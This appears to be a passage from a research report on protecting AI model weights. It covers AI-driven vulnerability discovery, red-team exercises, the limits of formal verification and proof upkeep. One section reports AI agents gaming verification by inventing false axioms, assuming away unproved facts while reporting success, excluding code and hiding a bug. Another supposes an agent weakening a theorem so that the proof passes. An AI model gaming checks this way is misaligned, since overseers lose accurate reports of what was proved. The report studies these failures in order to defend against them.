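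At the other extreme, Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* how he received a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, which was of low severity (heise online, *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*). Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl (daily.dev, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*), so there may have been little left to find.

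The kind of flaw also affects the number of false positives. AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error automatically, and Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox. An automatic check can confirm that a program has broken an access rule only if someone has written the rule down. A developer should therefore not assume that 94% of reported flaws in its key service would be real.

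### Defenders can search more code, and so can attackers

Carlini and colleagues expect these tools to favour defenders in the long run, as fuzzers eventually did. A model developer can search its own code, which outsiders cannot read, and fix it without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that this was faster than open-source patching largely because they were fixing their own code.

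*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while the defender has to find and fix them all and install the patches. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. The security company VulnCheck expects other people, possibly including attackers, to find many of the same flaws independently.

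An AI search that finds no flaws may prove little. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 runs against its loader, at $20 each, and finds nothing. If the runs are independent, the 3/*n* rule puts the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per run at 0.3%. RAND's OC3 attackers, with up to $1 million, could afford 50,000 runs with the same model. Even if the true chance were 0.003%, a hundred times lower than the bound, they would have a 78% chance of finding at least one flaw. A more capable model would improve their odds.

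A clean audit from 2023 is therefore weaker evidence now than when the auditors signed it, even if nobody has changed the code. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws had survived years of expert review. A developer can repeat the search on a small loader whenever a stronger model appears, but the same search on a large stack of third-party software may produce more reports than the maintainers can handle.

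### Red-teaming against state attackers

A red team attacks the working system as an intruder would. It might combine a stolen password with a forgotten backup and a flaw in the key service, none of which would be enough alone.

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed detailed specifications for red-team exercises at AI companies. The experts they consulted ranked this project second for cost-effectiveness among possible security projects. Commercial red teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at high cost. But Gekker and colleagues write that "no commercial service can fully simulate" the most capable states (OC5). Thiergart and colleagues assume that such a state could also use access it had built up over decades.

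The proposal narrows this gap by giving the red team advantages that a state might obtain for itself:

- an insider's credentials
- network access of the kind that an unknown software flaw would provide
- entry to the building
- full knowledge of how the system works

A company can assume that its serving program contains an undiscovered flaw and give the red team control of that program. The exercise then tests whether the remaining defences protect the weights. Unlike the other testing methods, it does not depend on someone finding the flaw first.

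Gekker and colleagues want the specifications to state how many person-years of expert work an exercise needs, its budget and which tactics the red team may use, including malware and deceiving staff. Some exercises should take place without the security team's knowledge, to test whether it notices them. The company might have two weeks to fix urgent problems and four weeks to fix high-priority ones, after which the red team would test the repairs. The specifications should also cover weaknesses that the red team found but could not exploit in time, since a state would have more time, and explain how to share sensitive information with the red team safely.

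*AI Integrity* (2026), which mainly covers hidden tampering with models, recommends that the US government fund and organise red-team exercises at frontier companies. It cites Eligible Receiver 97 as a precedent. In that classified 1997 exercise, a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The paper notes that conventional red teams usually lack expertise in attacking AI models, while AI security specialists may lack the skills of state hackers.

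Gekker and colleagues include three employees of Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies and governments and so could profit from this proposal in particular. Two of the three co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the rankings. RAND gave the paper's disclosure of these interests to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method or recommendations favoured the company.

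## Why proofs do not cover a large stack from many vendors

Passing a test or withstanding an attack does not show that code is free of flaws. A proof could show this for each property it covers, so a developer might want proofs for all the software between the storage system and the accelerator. But that software is far larger than anything engineers have fully proved, and it comes from many companies, some of which keep their code secret.

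### How much code there is

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and Linux has about 40 million, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* The essay also gives the figures below for KVM and for Firecracker, Amazon's program for running small virtual machines. The other figures are rough sizes of public code collections, including tests.

| Software | Approximate lines of code | Can outsiders read it? |
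|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Firecracker | 50,000 | Yes |
| KVM, the hypervisor inside Linux | 150,000 | Yes |
| vLLM, a common serving program | Hundreds of thousands | Yes |
| Nvidia's kernel driver for Linux | One million | Yes, but not the firmware it loads |
| PyTorch | More than a million | Yes, but not the Nvidia libraries it calls |
| Linux | 40 million | Yes |

No server runs all of Linux, because much of it is drivers for hardware the server doesn't have. Even if a server needed only 1% of the code, that would be 400,000 lines, 40 times the size of seL4.

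The table also omits code that only the vendor can count. Nvidia published the source of its Linux kernel driver in 2022, but the driver relies on closed-source firmware on the accelerator for much of its work.

Researchers can now prove some of the code that runs on accelerators correct. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK built a tool that proved 83 of 149 GPU kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs. A GPU kernel is a small program that does part of a model's arithmetic, and is unrelated to an operating system kernel. The tool checks PTX, an intermediate language that Nvidia documents. Nvidia's closed compiler then turns PTX into the instructions that the chip runs, and a compiler error could make those instructions wrong even when the PTX was proved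 correct.

### Proof effort grows faster than code

Twice as much code seems to need about four times as much proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reaches this estimate in three steps. The work of proving grows in line with the length of the proof, the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, and the specification grows roughly in line with the code. If a project of *L* lines took *P* person-years to prove, a project of *n* lines would take:

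> *E*(*n*) = *P* × (*n*/*L*)²

The essay bases its estimates on seL4, whose proof took 20 person-years. The seL4 researchers thought they could do it again in eight. If proof effort grows with the square of code size, Linux would take 8 × 4,000² = 128 million person-years even at the lower figure. A 2008 estimate put the effort of writing Linux at 7,500 person-years. KVM alone would take 4,500 person-years to prove based on the original 20, which helps explain why the SeKVM researchers moved KVM's critical work into a small core before proving anything.

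The number of lines that a fixed amount of labor can verify grows only with the square root of proving speed. With 7,500 person-years and no help from AI, the formula gives a limit of about 190,000 lines. A tenfold speed-up raises this to about 610,000 lines, and a hundredfold speed-up to about 1.9 million.

These numbers are uncertain because they extrapolate from a single project to far larger systems, using a rule based on limited data, some of it from seL4 itself. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes the growth in difficulty as exponential, which would be even worse, though this may be a loose use of the word.

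The formula also assumes that someone proves the whole program as one piece. If engineers could split Linux into 4,000 parts of 10,000 lines and prove each one separately, the total effort would fall from 128 million person-years to 32,000. That works only if the parts affect each other solely through precise, narrow interfaces, which Linux does not enforce. Nearly all of its code shares one region of memory, so a faulty network driver can overwrite the data of any other part. With 4,000 parts, almost eight million pairs might interact.

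AI has already made some proofs much faster and cheaper. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool finished verifying Signal's messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500, while similar work had taken three specialists five months. That is about a 600-fold reduction in person-days. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

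The essay's estimate that AI would speed up verification by three to ten times over the next few years now looks too low for well-defined tasks. But a protocol or library with a clear purpose is easier to verify than a serving program whose developers never wrote down what it must not do. A proof about one library also doesn't cover mistakes in the programs that call it.

### Proofs that depend on their neighbours

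Every proof about a component assumes something about the rest of the system. Suppose the loader decrypts weights into a buffer, sends them to the accelerator, then calls another company's routine to wipe the buffer. Both pieces of code have proofs:

```
loader:  the length it passes is exactly the length of the buffer
wiper:   if the length is below 2^32, every byte becomes zero
```

The loader passes a length of 2³² + 4,096 bytes. The wiper stores the length in a 32-bit number, which truncates it to 4,096, so more than four billion bytes of plaintext weights stay in memory. Both proofs are still correct, because the wiper's proof covers only buffers below a size limit that the loader was never proved to respect.

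To combine two such proofs, an engineer has to show that what one component guarantees implies what the next one assumes. If *G*₁ is the loader's guarantee and *A*₂ is the wiper's assumption, the missing step is:

> *G*₁ implies *A*₂.

It is false here, and an SMT solver would immediately find a counterexample if somebody wrote both statements in the same formal language. Vendors more often put such limits in a manual or don't document them.

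Confidentiality can fail even when each component meets its own specification. Suppose one component hides a byte *s* of the data key by publishing *s* XOR *r*, where *r* is a fresh random byte, and sends *r* to a second component. The published byte alone reveals nothing about *s*. The second component copies its input to a log, which is harmless if that input is public. An attacker who reads both the published byte and the log can recover *s* by calculating (*s* XOR *r*) XOR *r*. The leak occurs because the first component treats *r* as secret and the second treats it as public.

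This kind of gap broke WPA2, the usual protection for Wi-Fi at the time, which billions of devices used. Researchers had proved that the WPA2 handshake kept its encryption key secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could still make a device install the same key twice. Reinstalling the key reset a counter that was never supposed to repeat, which exposed some of the traffic. The proofs did not model when a device installs the key, so the attack did not contradict them.

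### Fifty components

The chance of a sound system falls quickly as the number of components grows. Suppose a stack has 50 components, each free of exploitable flaws with probability 0.99, and that flaws in one are independent of flaws in the others. The probability that all 50 are sound is:

> 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

For the whole stack to be sound with probability 0.99, each of the 50 components would have to be sound with probability 0.9998. This calculation leaves out the interfaces between components. If the components form a chain with 49 interfaces, and each component and interface is right with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are right falls to 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37.

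The components are probably not independent, though, because they share compilers, libraries and sometimes copied code, and because programmers who think in similar ways make the same mistakes. Without assuming independence, the probability that all 50 are sound could be anywhere from 0.50, if no two are ever flawed together, to 0.99, if they are always flawed together. Shared code raises this probability, because one good library makes many programs safer. But one flaw found in shared code may also let an attacker into many components at once, including those meant to back each other up.

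### Where flaws in verified systems turn up

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that had machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several machines that have to agree on its data. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, came from different teams, and the researchers examined them by reading the code and testing it. They found 16 bugs:

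| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the proved part and the operating system or network | 11 | A server that failed to open a saved file carried on as if the file did not exist, and lost data |
| Specification | 3 | One specification did not ensure that the system carried out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 2 | A tool could report success after its prover had crashed |

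*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* found no bugs in the protocol logic that the proofs covered, and seL4's proofs have held up similarly. The bugs clustered in the specifications and in the unverified code that handles files, network messages and calls to the operating system. A key service relies on the same kinds of code, and its specification can also have gaps. If the specification doesn't require each approval to take effect exactly once, one approval could release the weights twice.

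The sample is small, and the systems were research prototypes whose authors had put most of their effort into the proofs. Commercial teams may write better interface code. But later findings are similar. A 2024 paper cited in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including one of Amazon's encryption libraries. The chief executive of Antithesis, a software testing company with an obvious interest in the claim, told Inc. Russia that the company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further defects in the verified code with its own tests.

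Newer systems can also have gaps between what is proved and what runs. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Its developers used Lean to prove properties of the protocol, including that a proof reveals nothing it should keep secret. But they do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026), so someone has to compare the Lean statements by hand.

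No part of the program that creates FlashProve's proofs has been formally verified. This matters little to a customer checking a reply, because the verifier should reject a bad proof. It matters more to the owner of the weights, because the program reads the weights and sends the customer nearly 19 megabytes with each 1,024-token request. The secrecy theorem protects the owner only if the program follows the protocol.

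AI may make mistakes in specifications harder to notice. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proofs and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security. Even if AI writes the code, the specification and the proof, a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what the owner of the weights wants.

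### Code that the customer cannot read

A model developer who buys accelerators cannot prove that the firmware is secure when the vendor keeps its source code secret, even if attestation shows that the firmware is the approved version.

In principle, an engineer can prove facts about a compiled program without its source. Working on the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, and the method works for any programming language. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what he believes is the first published proof to cover the whole behaviour of a Linux process running such a program, including its copy of the standard C library.

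To apply the method to a vendor's firmware, an engineer would need a copy of the file, a formal model of the processor that runs it, and details of how the firmware controls the hardware around it. Many of these details are trade secrets. The engineer would also have to work out the specification from the code, and could easily include a bug in it as intended behaviour.

A vendor could write the proofs itself. Nvidia has used SPARK, a programming language built for formal proof, for some of its security firmware. It is also among the chip makers testing Aristotle, an AI agent for proofs about C code and chip designs, according to Inc. Russia. Such proofs may well make the product safer, but a customer who can inspect neither the code nor the theorem has to take the vendor's word for what it proved, as Amazon's customers do for now with the Nitro Isolation Engine.

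*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a harder version of this problem, in which countries do not trust each other's hardware or software. It concludes that vendors may need to disclose the relevant parts of their designs, and that someone would then have to confirm that the designs are authentic, test them thoroughly and fix any flaws they find. Authenticity matters because a vendor could disclose one design and ship another. A single company buying accelerators has less power than a government to demand any of this.

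### Flaws where vendors' code meets

Recent flaws in the software that runs AI models have occurred at these boundaries. A container is a packaged program that Linux isolates from the rest of the server, and the Nvidia Container Toolkit gives containers access to the server's accelerators. In September 2024, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container reach the host server's files. An attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and it issued another in February 2025.

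In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a different flaw in the same toolkit. A helper program that ran with full privileges on the host accepted settings from the container it was preparing, so a malicious container could take over the server and any other customer's models on it. A proof that Linux separates containers correctly would not have prevented this, because the helper ran outside the container and Linux correctly allowed its actions. The proof would have had to assume that no privileged program takes instructions from a container, which was false for this toolkit.

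In August 2025, Wiz found a chain of flaws in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server that let an outsider without an account take control of the server and steal its models. An error message revealed the internal name of a block of shared memory, and a function that let users register their own blocks of memory did not check whether a name belonged to one of Triton's internal blocks. The leaked name would have been nearly useless if that function had checked it. A specification for the error messages alone might well have allowed them to include the name, since the name gives no access by itself.

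Both products came from one vendor, but copying can spread a flaw across many vendors. In *ShadowMQ* (2025), the security company Oligo describes how Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building AI applications, unpacked messages from the network with pickle, which can run code as it loads data. Anyone who could reach that connection could run a program on the server. Meta fixed this in 2024, but Oligo then found the same unsafe pattern in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. In some cases, the developers had copied it from one another. For example, a note in one SGLang file listed it as adapted from vLLM.

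When Oligo published its findings, Nvidia and Modular had fixed their versions, SGLang's fix was incomplete and Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. A developer who ran two of these programs for variety might have had the same flaw in both, though the 50-component calculation would have counted the programs as independent.

### Building the whole stack from scratch

One way to avoid vendor boundaries is to write the whole stack from scratch. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a group of AI agents to build a system from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The work took five weeks and used ordinary consumer subscriptions, whereas earlier verified stacks took expert teams years. Each layer is verified to some degree, which the paper specifies.

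A specialist in formal methods wrote the paper, and he does not claim that others could repeat the result. He also controlled both sides of every interface, so when one proof needed an assumption, he could change the neighbouring layer to make it true. A model developer using Nvidia's accelerators, Linux and PyTorch can't do that.

Replacing one vendor's component with a verified one is often difficult too. miTLS, a verified program for encrypted internet connections, took about ten years to develop, but few organisations use it. Its functions differ from OpenSSL's, so developers of programs that use OpenSSL would have to rewrite their connection code to switch. PyTorch would be much harder to replace, because thousands of other programs depend on it.

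### What experts expect of formal verification

Society Speaks' public discussion page *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a June 2026 RAND study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. RAND has also paid for a practical test of the question. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan by Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. to use AI to help verify about 1,200 lines of Linux that carry out the handshake of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. The companies want to prove that the code follows the protocol and has no memory errors, and to do so faster than people could by hand.

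The target is well chosen, because the code is in use and has a published protocol as its specification, but it is only about 0.003% of Linux. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a plan for a data centre that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, likewise applies formal methods to selected high-assurance components and keeps their features to a minimum.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among priorities for AI security, just below a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights. Formal verification was not among the six priorities they considered most cost-effective.

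The ranking is only weak evidence about code that protects weights. Gekker and colleagues define the priority as building provable mechanisms that stop an AI system from taking specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission. This overlaps with protecting weights from thieves but is a different task. Gekker and colleagues also disclose that one of them co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for overseeing AI agents, and that the paper's recommendation on formal verification could expand the company's market.

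## Keeping proofs valid when the code changes

A proof covers one version of a program. After a developer edits the code, recompiles it or updates a library it calls, the proof may no longer apply to what runs on the server. The effort of repairing proofs therefore limits how much code a developer can keep verified, even if AI makes the first proof easy to produce.

### What one patch can invalidate

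Suppose a loader has one function that copies part of the weight file into a buffer and another that decrypts whatever is in the buffer. The copying function's specification assumes that callers never request data beyond the end of the file. A researcher reports that a malformed header can make the loader request such data, so the function copies neighbouring memory, which might include the data key. A programmer writes an urgent two-line patch that returns an error for these requests.

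| What the patch affects | Effect | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The old proof has no case for the new branch | The prover checks the function again, and an engineer repairs the proof if the check fails |
| Specification | It says that the function always fills the buffer, which is now false | A person decides what the buffer should contain after an error |
| Other components' assumptions | The decryption function's proof assumes a full buffer, but after an error the buffer still holds the previous piece of the file | An engineer changes the decryption function and its proof |
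| Compiled binary | The compiler may rearrange code that nobody edited, including masks that protect the key | A tool such as Binsec/Rel checks the machine code again |
| Attestation measurement | The patched loader has a new hash, so the key service refuses to send it the data key | The developer approves the new measurement and removes the old one |

If the first four rows take two weeks, the developer has to decide what to run in the meantime. The old version has a flaw that at least one outsider knows about, while the patched version would receive the data key without a complete proof. Patching first is usually better, because an attacker who knows the flaw needs only one malformed file, and the patch may well be correct. But hurried patches do go wrong. One of Amazon's early timing fixes for s2n, its library for encrypted connections, led to another flaw, and Nvidia's first fix for its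 container toolkit was incomplete.

The developer could also stop loading models until the proof is ready, which may be acceptable for a few days if the existing servers keep running. A quicker compromise is to prove one narrow property before release, such as that the copying function never reads outside the file. An SMT solver can often check this in seconds, and engineers can finish the full proof later.

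### Continuous verification of s2n

Amazon and Galois set up proofs for s2n that rerun whenever a programmer submits a change. The proofs cover the random number generator, the handshake that opens an encrypted connection, and HMAC, a standard way to calculate a tag from a message and a secret key. A key service could use HMAC to calculate the tags it checks before releasing a data key.

The engineers separated the parts of the HMAC proof that rarely change from the parts that change often. A proof in Rocq shows that HMAC's output looks random to anyone without the key, provided the underlying hash function meets certain assumptions. This proof depends on the published standard, so engineers rerun it only if the standard changes. For each code change, SAW, which Apple also used, compares the C code with a detailed Cryptol model. It checks all 108 combinations of six hash functions, three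 key sizes and six message sizes in about ten minutes. If the comparison fails, the programmer gets a warning, as with a failed test.

Most edits inside a function don't require changes to the proof, because SAW works out what the new code computes and uses a solver to check whether this still matches the model. Programmers can also add a field to a data structure without changing the proof, such as one for logging, as long as it doesn't affect the calculation. An engineer has to update the proof when someone changes a function's arguments or adds data that the calculation uses.

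In about a year, the proofs ran 956 times. Engineers had to update them three times and finished each update before the code review ended. Many of the runs followed edits to code that the proofs did not cover, so these figures do not measure how often a change to verified code breaks a proof. The first proofs took about three months of work each for HMAC and the random number generator, and eight months for the handshake.

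The engineers also keep deliberately broken versions of the code and check that the proofs fail on them. This guards against a tool update that makes the prover accept everything.

Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, two of whom worked for Galois, write in *Formal Methods at Scale* that rerunning the proofs means "incorrect code cannot enter production". This claim is too broad, because the HMAC proof assumes that the hash functions and the compiler are correct, and it covers only selected message sizes. The evidence better supports their more modest point that proofs need careful initial design to survive later edits.

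### Upkeep of the seL4 proofs

The seL4 proofs are much more detailed, and people wrote most of their steps by hand. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that repairing the proofs took about a person-year after the seL4 team added a single feature, reply capabilities, which are tokens that let one program answer another's request. That is about one-twentieth of the effort of the original proof.

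Such costs discourage changes. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how engineers build verified software, quotes a review that called seL4's verification a "powerful disincentive to changing the kernel". This may be an advantage for a key service, since every new feature can introduce flaws, but it would be a serious problem for accelerator drivers, which have to support new chips.

Even adding a new security proof can break old ones. To prove that seL4 prevents certain timing leaks, researchers needed to record which memory addresses the kernel touches. Recording them in the existing model would make many steps that only read data change the model's state. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) therefore puts the new reasoning in a separate model, which the researchers still have to connect to the original proofs.

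### Proofs that fail for no good reason

Proofs that rely on an SMT solver can also fail after harmless edits. The solver searches for a proof within a time limit, and renaming a variable or moving a definition can change the order of its search, so that it runs out of time on a fact it proved earlier. The fact is still true, but the build fails and someone has to find out why. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) reports that large projects at Microsoft and Amazon have had this problem.

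Mariposa is a tool that measures it. It makes changes that cannot affect the right answer, such as renaming variables and reordering constraints, and records how often the solver still succeeds. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) gives Mariposa results for two storage systems written for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust code with an SMT solver:

| Project | Solver queries | Unstable | Not solved |
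|---|---|---|---|
| IronKV | 363 | 0 | 0 |
| Splinter | 1,472 | 5 (0.34%) | 9 (0.61%) |

Verus programs tend to be more stable than those written for similar tools, according to the paper, so other projects may do worse. If just five unstable queries each failed after a tenth of all edits, independently of one another, about 41% of edits would trigger at least one false alarm. Programmers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore real alarms.

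Two later tools are designed to reduce instability. Shake removes facts that the solver probably does not need, and Cazamariposas looks for the facts that cause the instability and suggests repairs.

### How many people repairs would need

As an illustration, suppose programmers make 20 changes a day to a verified part of the serving stack, 5% of the changes break a proof, and each repair takes two person-days:

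> 20 × 0.05 × 2 = 2 person-days of repairs per day.

Keeping up with repairs would take two people working full time. On average, about two proofs would be broken at any moment, so the developer would almost always be delaying a change or running code without a complete proof. With one person, the backlog would grow by one proof every two days and reach 125 after a 250-day working year.

These rates are invented, and real ones vary widely. s2n needed three proof updates in a year, which one engineer could handle alongside other work. A single change like seL4's reply capabilities would occupy both people for six months.

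### Four AI experiments from 2026

AI agents could change this calculation if they can repair existing proofs as well as write new ones. The best data come from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed agents running Anthropic's Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel for teaching. Their proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so the compiler is not in the trusted computing base. A developer who verified a loader this way could approve the measurement of the same file the proof covers.

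The drawback is that any edit can move code to new addresses and break proofs throughout the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times and could measure 25 of the repairs. The median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because a programmer had added a check and the specification had to change too. Urgent security patches often make this kind of change, so the slow case is more relevant to the patching dilemma, though it is still far quicker than two weeks.

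Three other experiments focused on building verified software. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* used a system called CryptoProver to verify Curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal, without changing its code. Philipp had agents write security software in SPARK. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes the stack, from application to chip design, that Jason Hickey's agents built.

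| Experiment | Size | Reported cost | Human work | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoProver | 2,031 checks passed | $467; 11.4 hours of machine time | Wrote the interface specifications and chose the order of work | 48 axioms, Verus and its solver |
| Philipp | 77,700 lines of code | €150 for three modules | 16 hours of supervision for those modules | Compiler, random number source and network connections |
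| *AI with Authority* | 16,068 lines of Lean for the compiler, operating software and application; 22,679 lines of agent-written hardware code | Consumer subscriptions; total not given | 37 hours during the last five days | The tools that compare hardware designs, and the manufacturing process |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | 6,657 lines of kernel code; 1.6 million lines of Rocq | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented machines | 6,058 prompts over 102 days | Rocq and the model of the hardware |

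All four accounts come from the researchers themselves. They have published code or proofs, so outsiders can rerun many of the checks, but the costs and working hours are harder to confirm.

The savings are also less certain than the low costs suggest. Inc. Russia described what appears to be the CryptoProver result as a verification of Signal's messaging protocol, but the result covers only a library that Signal uses. The five months that the original developers reported for the same library are calendar time, not hours worked, and CryptoProver started from specifications that people had already written, so the researchers say the five months and CryptoProver's 11.4 hours are not directly comparable.

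Philipp estimates that agents reduced the supervision needed by a factor of 20 to 40. He bases this on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, which took a junior developer about six weeks but required about six hours of supervision from Philipp when agents did the work. He calls the comparison illustrative. Hickey withdrew his cost ratio after a second run changed it by a factor of 52.

The proofs also do not cover everything that the agents built. In the first version of Hickey's chip design, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs that Lean had checked. Agents wrote the rest directly in hardware code, and no physical chip exists yet. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that xv6 keeps its internal data consistent, but did not prove that one program cannot learn another's secrets. A developer who wanted to isolate a key service would still need to prove that.

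### How agents cheated the checks

An early version of CryptoProver reported completing 97.1% of the proofs for the library. The researchers audited the result and found that 11 proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. One axiom was that any string of bytes correctly encodes any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs in others.

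The agent's instructions had prohibited both practices, but software enforced only one rule, which stopped the agent from changing the specification it had to prove. That rule held through all 451 rounds of work. The researchers then added software checks for the other rules. In a fresh session, the same model also proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45. The model could do the work, so the failure lay mostly in how the researchers had supervised it.

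Agents in other experiments found similar shortcuts. Philipp's agent could not prove part of the encryption scheme ML-KEM, so it told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. After he prohibited this, agents excluded pieces of code from verification. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as those around network connections, so Philipp relies on people to review them.

An agent working on xv6 failed to notice a bug that made a proof impossible, and it changed the kernel and added an axiom that hid the problem. Separately, a theorem about recovery from power failures assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it did not cover real recovery. The agents had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read it in full. They discovered the problem when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

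### Repairs that change the question

Repairing a proof gives an agent more opportunities of this kind, because the theorem already exists and the agent may be able to edit it. Suppose a patch breaks the proof of this rule:

> The key service releases the data key only to an approved loader.

An agent could get the proof to pass by adding "if debugging is off" to the start of the rule. The proof assistant would correctly accept the weaker theorem, which does not cover what happens when debugging is on.

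*CAPRI* (2026) describes a defence for Isabelle proofs. The developer lists the text that must not change and the part of the proof that a repair agent may edit. Isabelle checks the proof, and a separate program checks that the agent obeyed these limits. For a key service, the specification could be in a file that the agent cannot write to, and any change to it could require approval from two people.

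People can also lose track of a specification through a series of small edits. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project that began with nine files of definitions and theorems about controlling two water tanks. The researchers used ChatGPT to explore proofs, and Isabelle accepted the finished work. When they compared it with the original outline, they found altered definitions, assumptions and claims, which they call "theory drift".

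A strict edit limit cannot handle every patch. In the loader example, the specification has to change because the copying function can now return an error. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a similar case in a verified garbage collector, a program that frees unused memory. Researchers extended the collector to handle data that changes after creation, which made a central assumption of the old proof false. An agent helped repair the proof, but the paper describes the work as supervised maintenance, not autonomous proving.

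Whether agents can maintain the proofs they write is still mostly unknown. The CryptoProver paper calls this a pressing open question. The xv6 repairs are encouraging, but they took place within one project, and the two people who had designed the proof directed them.

### Could proof replace patching?

In *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, which develops verification tools, argues that defenders will lose if they rely on patching flaws one by one, even though Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month with the help of AI. Galois hopes that proving a system correct will become "the last patch you need", with AI producing proofs of critical components with little effort.

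The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* introduces host Nathan Labenz's interview with Byron Cook of AWS and Kathleen Fisher, who directed RAND's cybersecurity initiative. Labenz expects that within "the next generation or two" language models will write more secure code than people can, which would let society rewrite much of its software.

The strongest evidence for this view is that agents can now do work that was recently too laborious to attempt. Verifying xv6 exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. After each recompilation, the agents usually repaired more than a million lines of proof in under an hour, which few engineers would agree to do by hand.

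But a component would still need patches after it was proved. Someone may discover that the specification omitted a property, as Philipp did when his SSH program passed every proof with two inputs swapped. New hardware can also make an assumption false. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their processor model three times, and adapting to one of those updates took 10.9 hours of agent time.

The tools that support a proof can also be wrong. While moving the xv6 proofs from Rocq to Lean, an agent found that a translation tool had misrepresented the processor in Lean. For a condition "*A* and *B*", the processor model should skip *B* when *A* is false, but the Lean version ran both. A proof based on that version could have been valid in Lean but wrong about the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also compared their model with an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies.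 Many were harmless, but one showed that the model wrongly assumed a disk always handles requests in order.

Using two proof assistants can expose a fault in either one, but not a mistake in a specification that both share.

AI also makes code easier to produce, which gives engineers more to prove. The study of seL4 and other large projects cited in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If those statements grow in proportion to the code, a tenfold gain in proving speed would not keep up with a tenfold growth in code.

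Using agents to repair proofs may make more frequent changes easier to handle. Suppose coding agents raise the earlier rate from 20 changes a day to 200, and 5% still break a proof, so ten proofs need repair each day. If each repair took a person two days, the work would require a team of 20. If nine of the repairs took agents the xv6 median of 35 minutes and one took 12.2 hours, they would need about 17 hours of running time a day, which several agents could share. If the slow repair involved a new specification, as it did for xv6, someone would also have to read a changed security rule every day and decide whether it still protected the weights.

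## Limiting what can leave so that less code needs proof

If nobody can prove that the drivers, libraries and serving program are secure, a developer can assume that an attacker already controls them and limit the data that leaves the system. A small device on each outgoing connection can cap the transfer rate, and engineers then have to verify the device rather than the millions of lines of code behind it. The cap does not stop a 32-byte data key from leaking, so code that handles keys still needs its own proofs.

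### How long the weights take to leave

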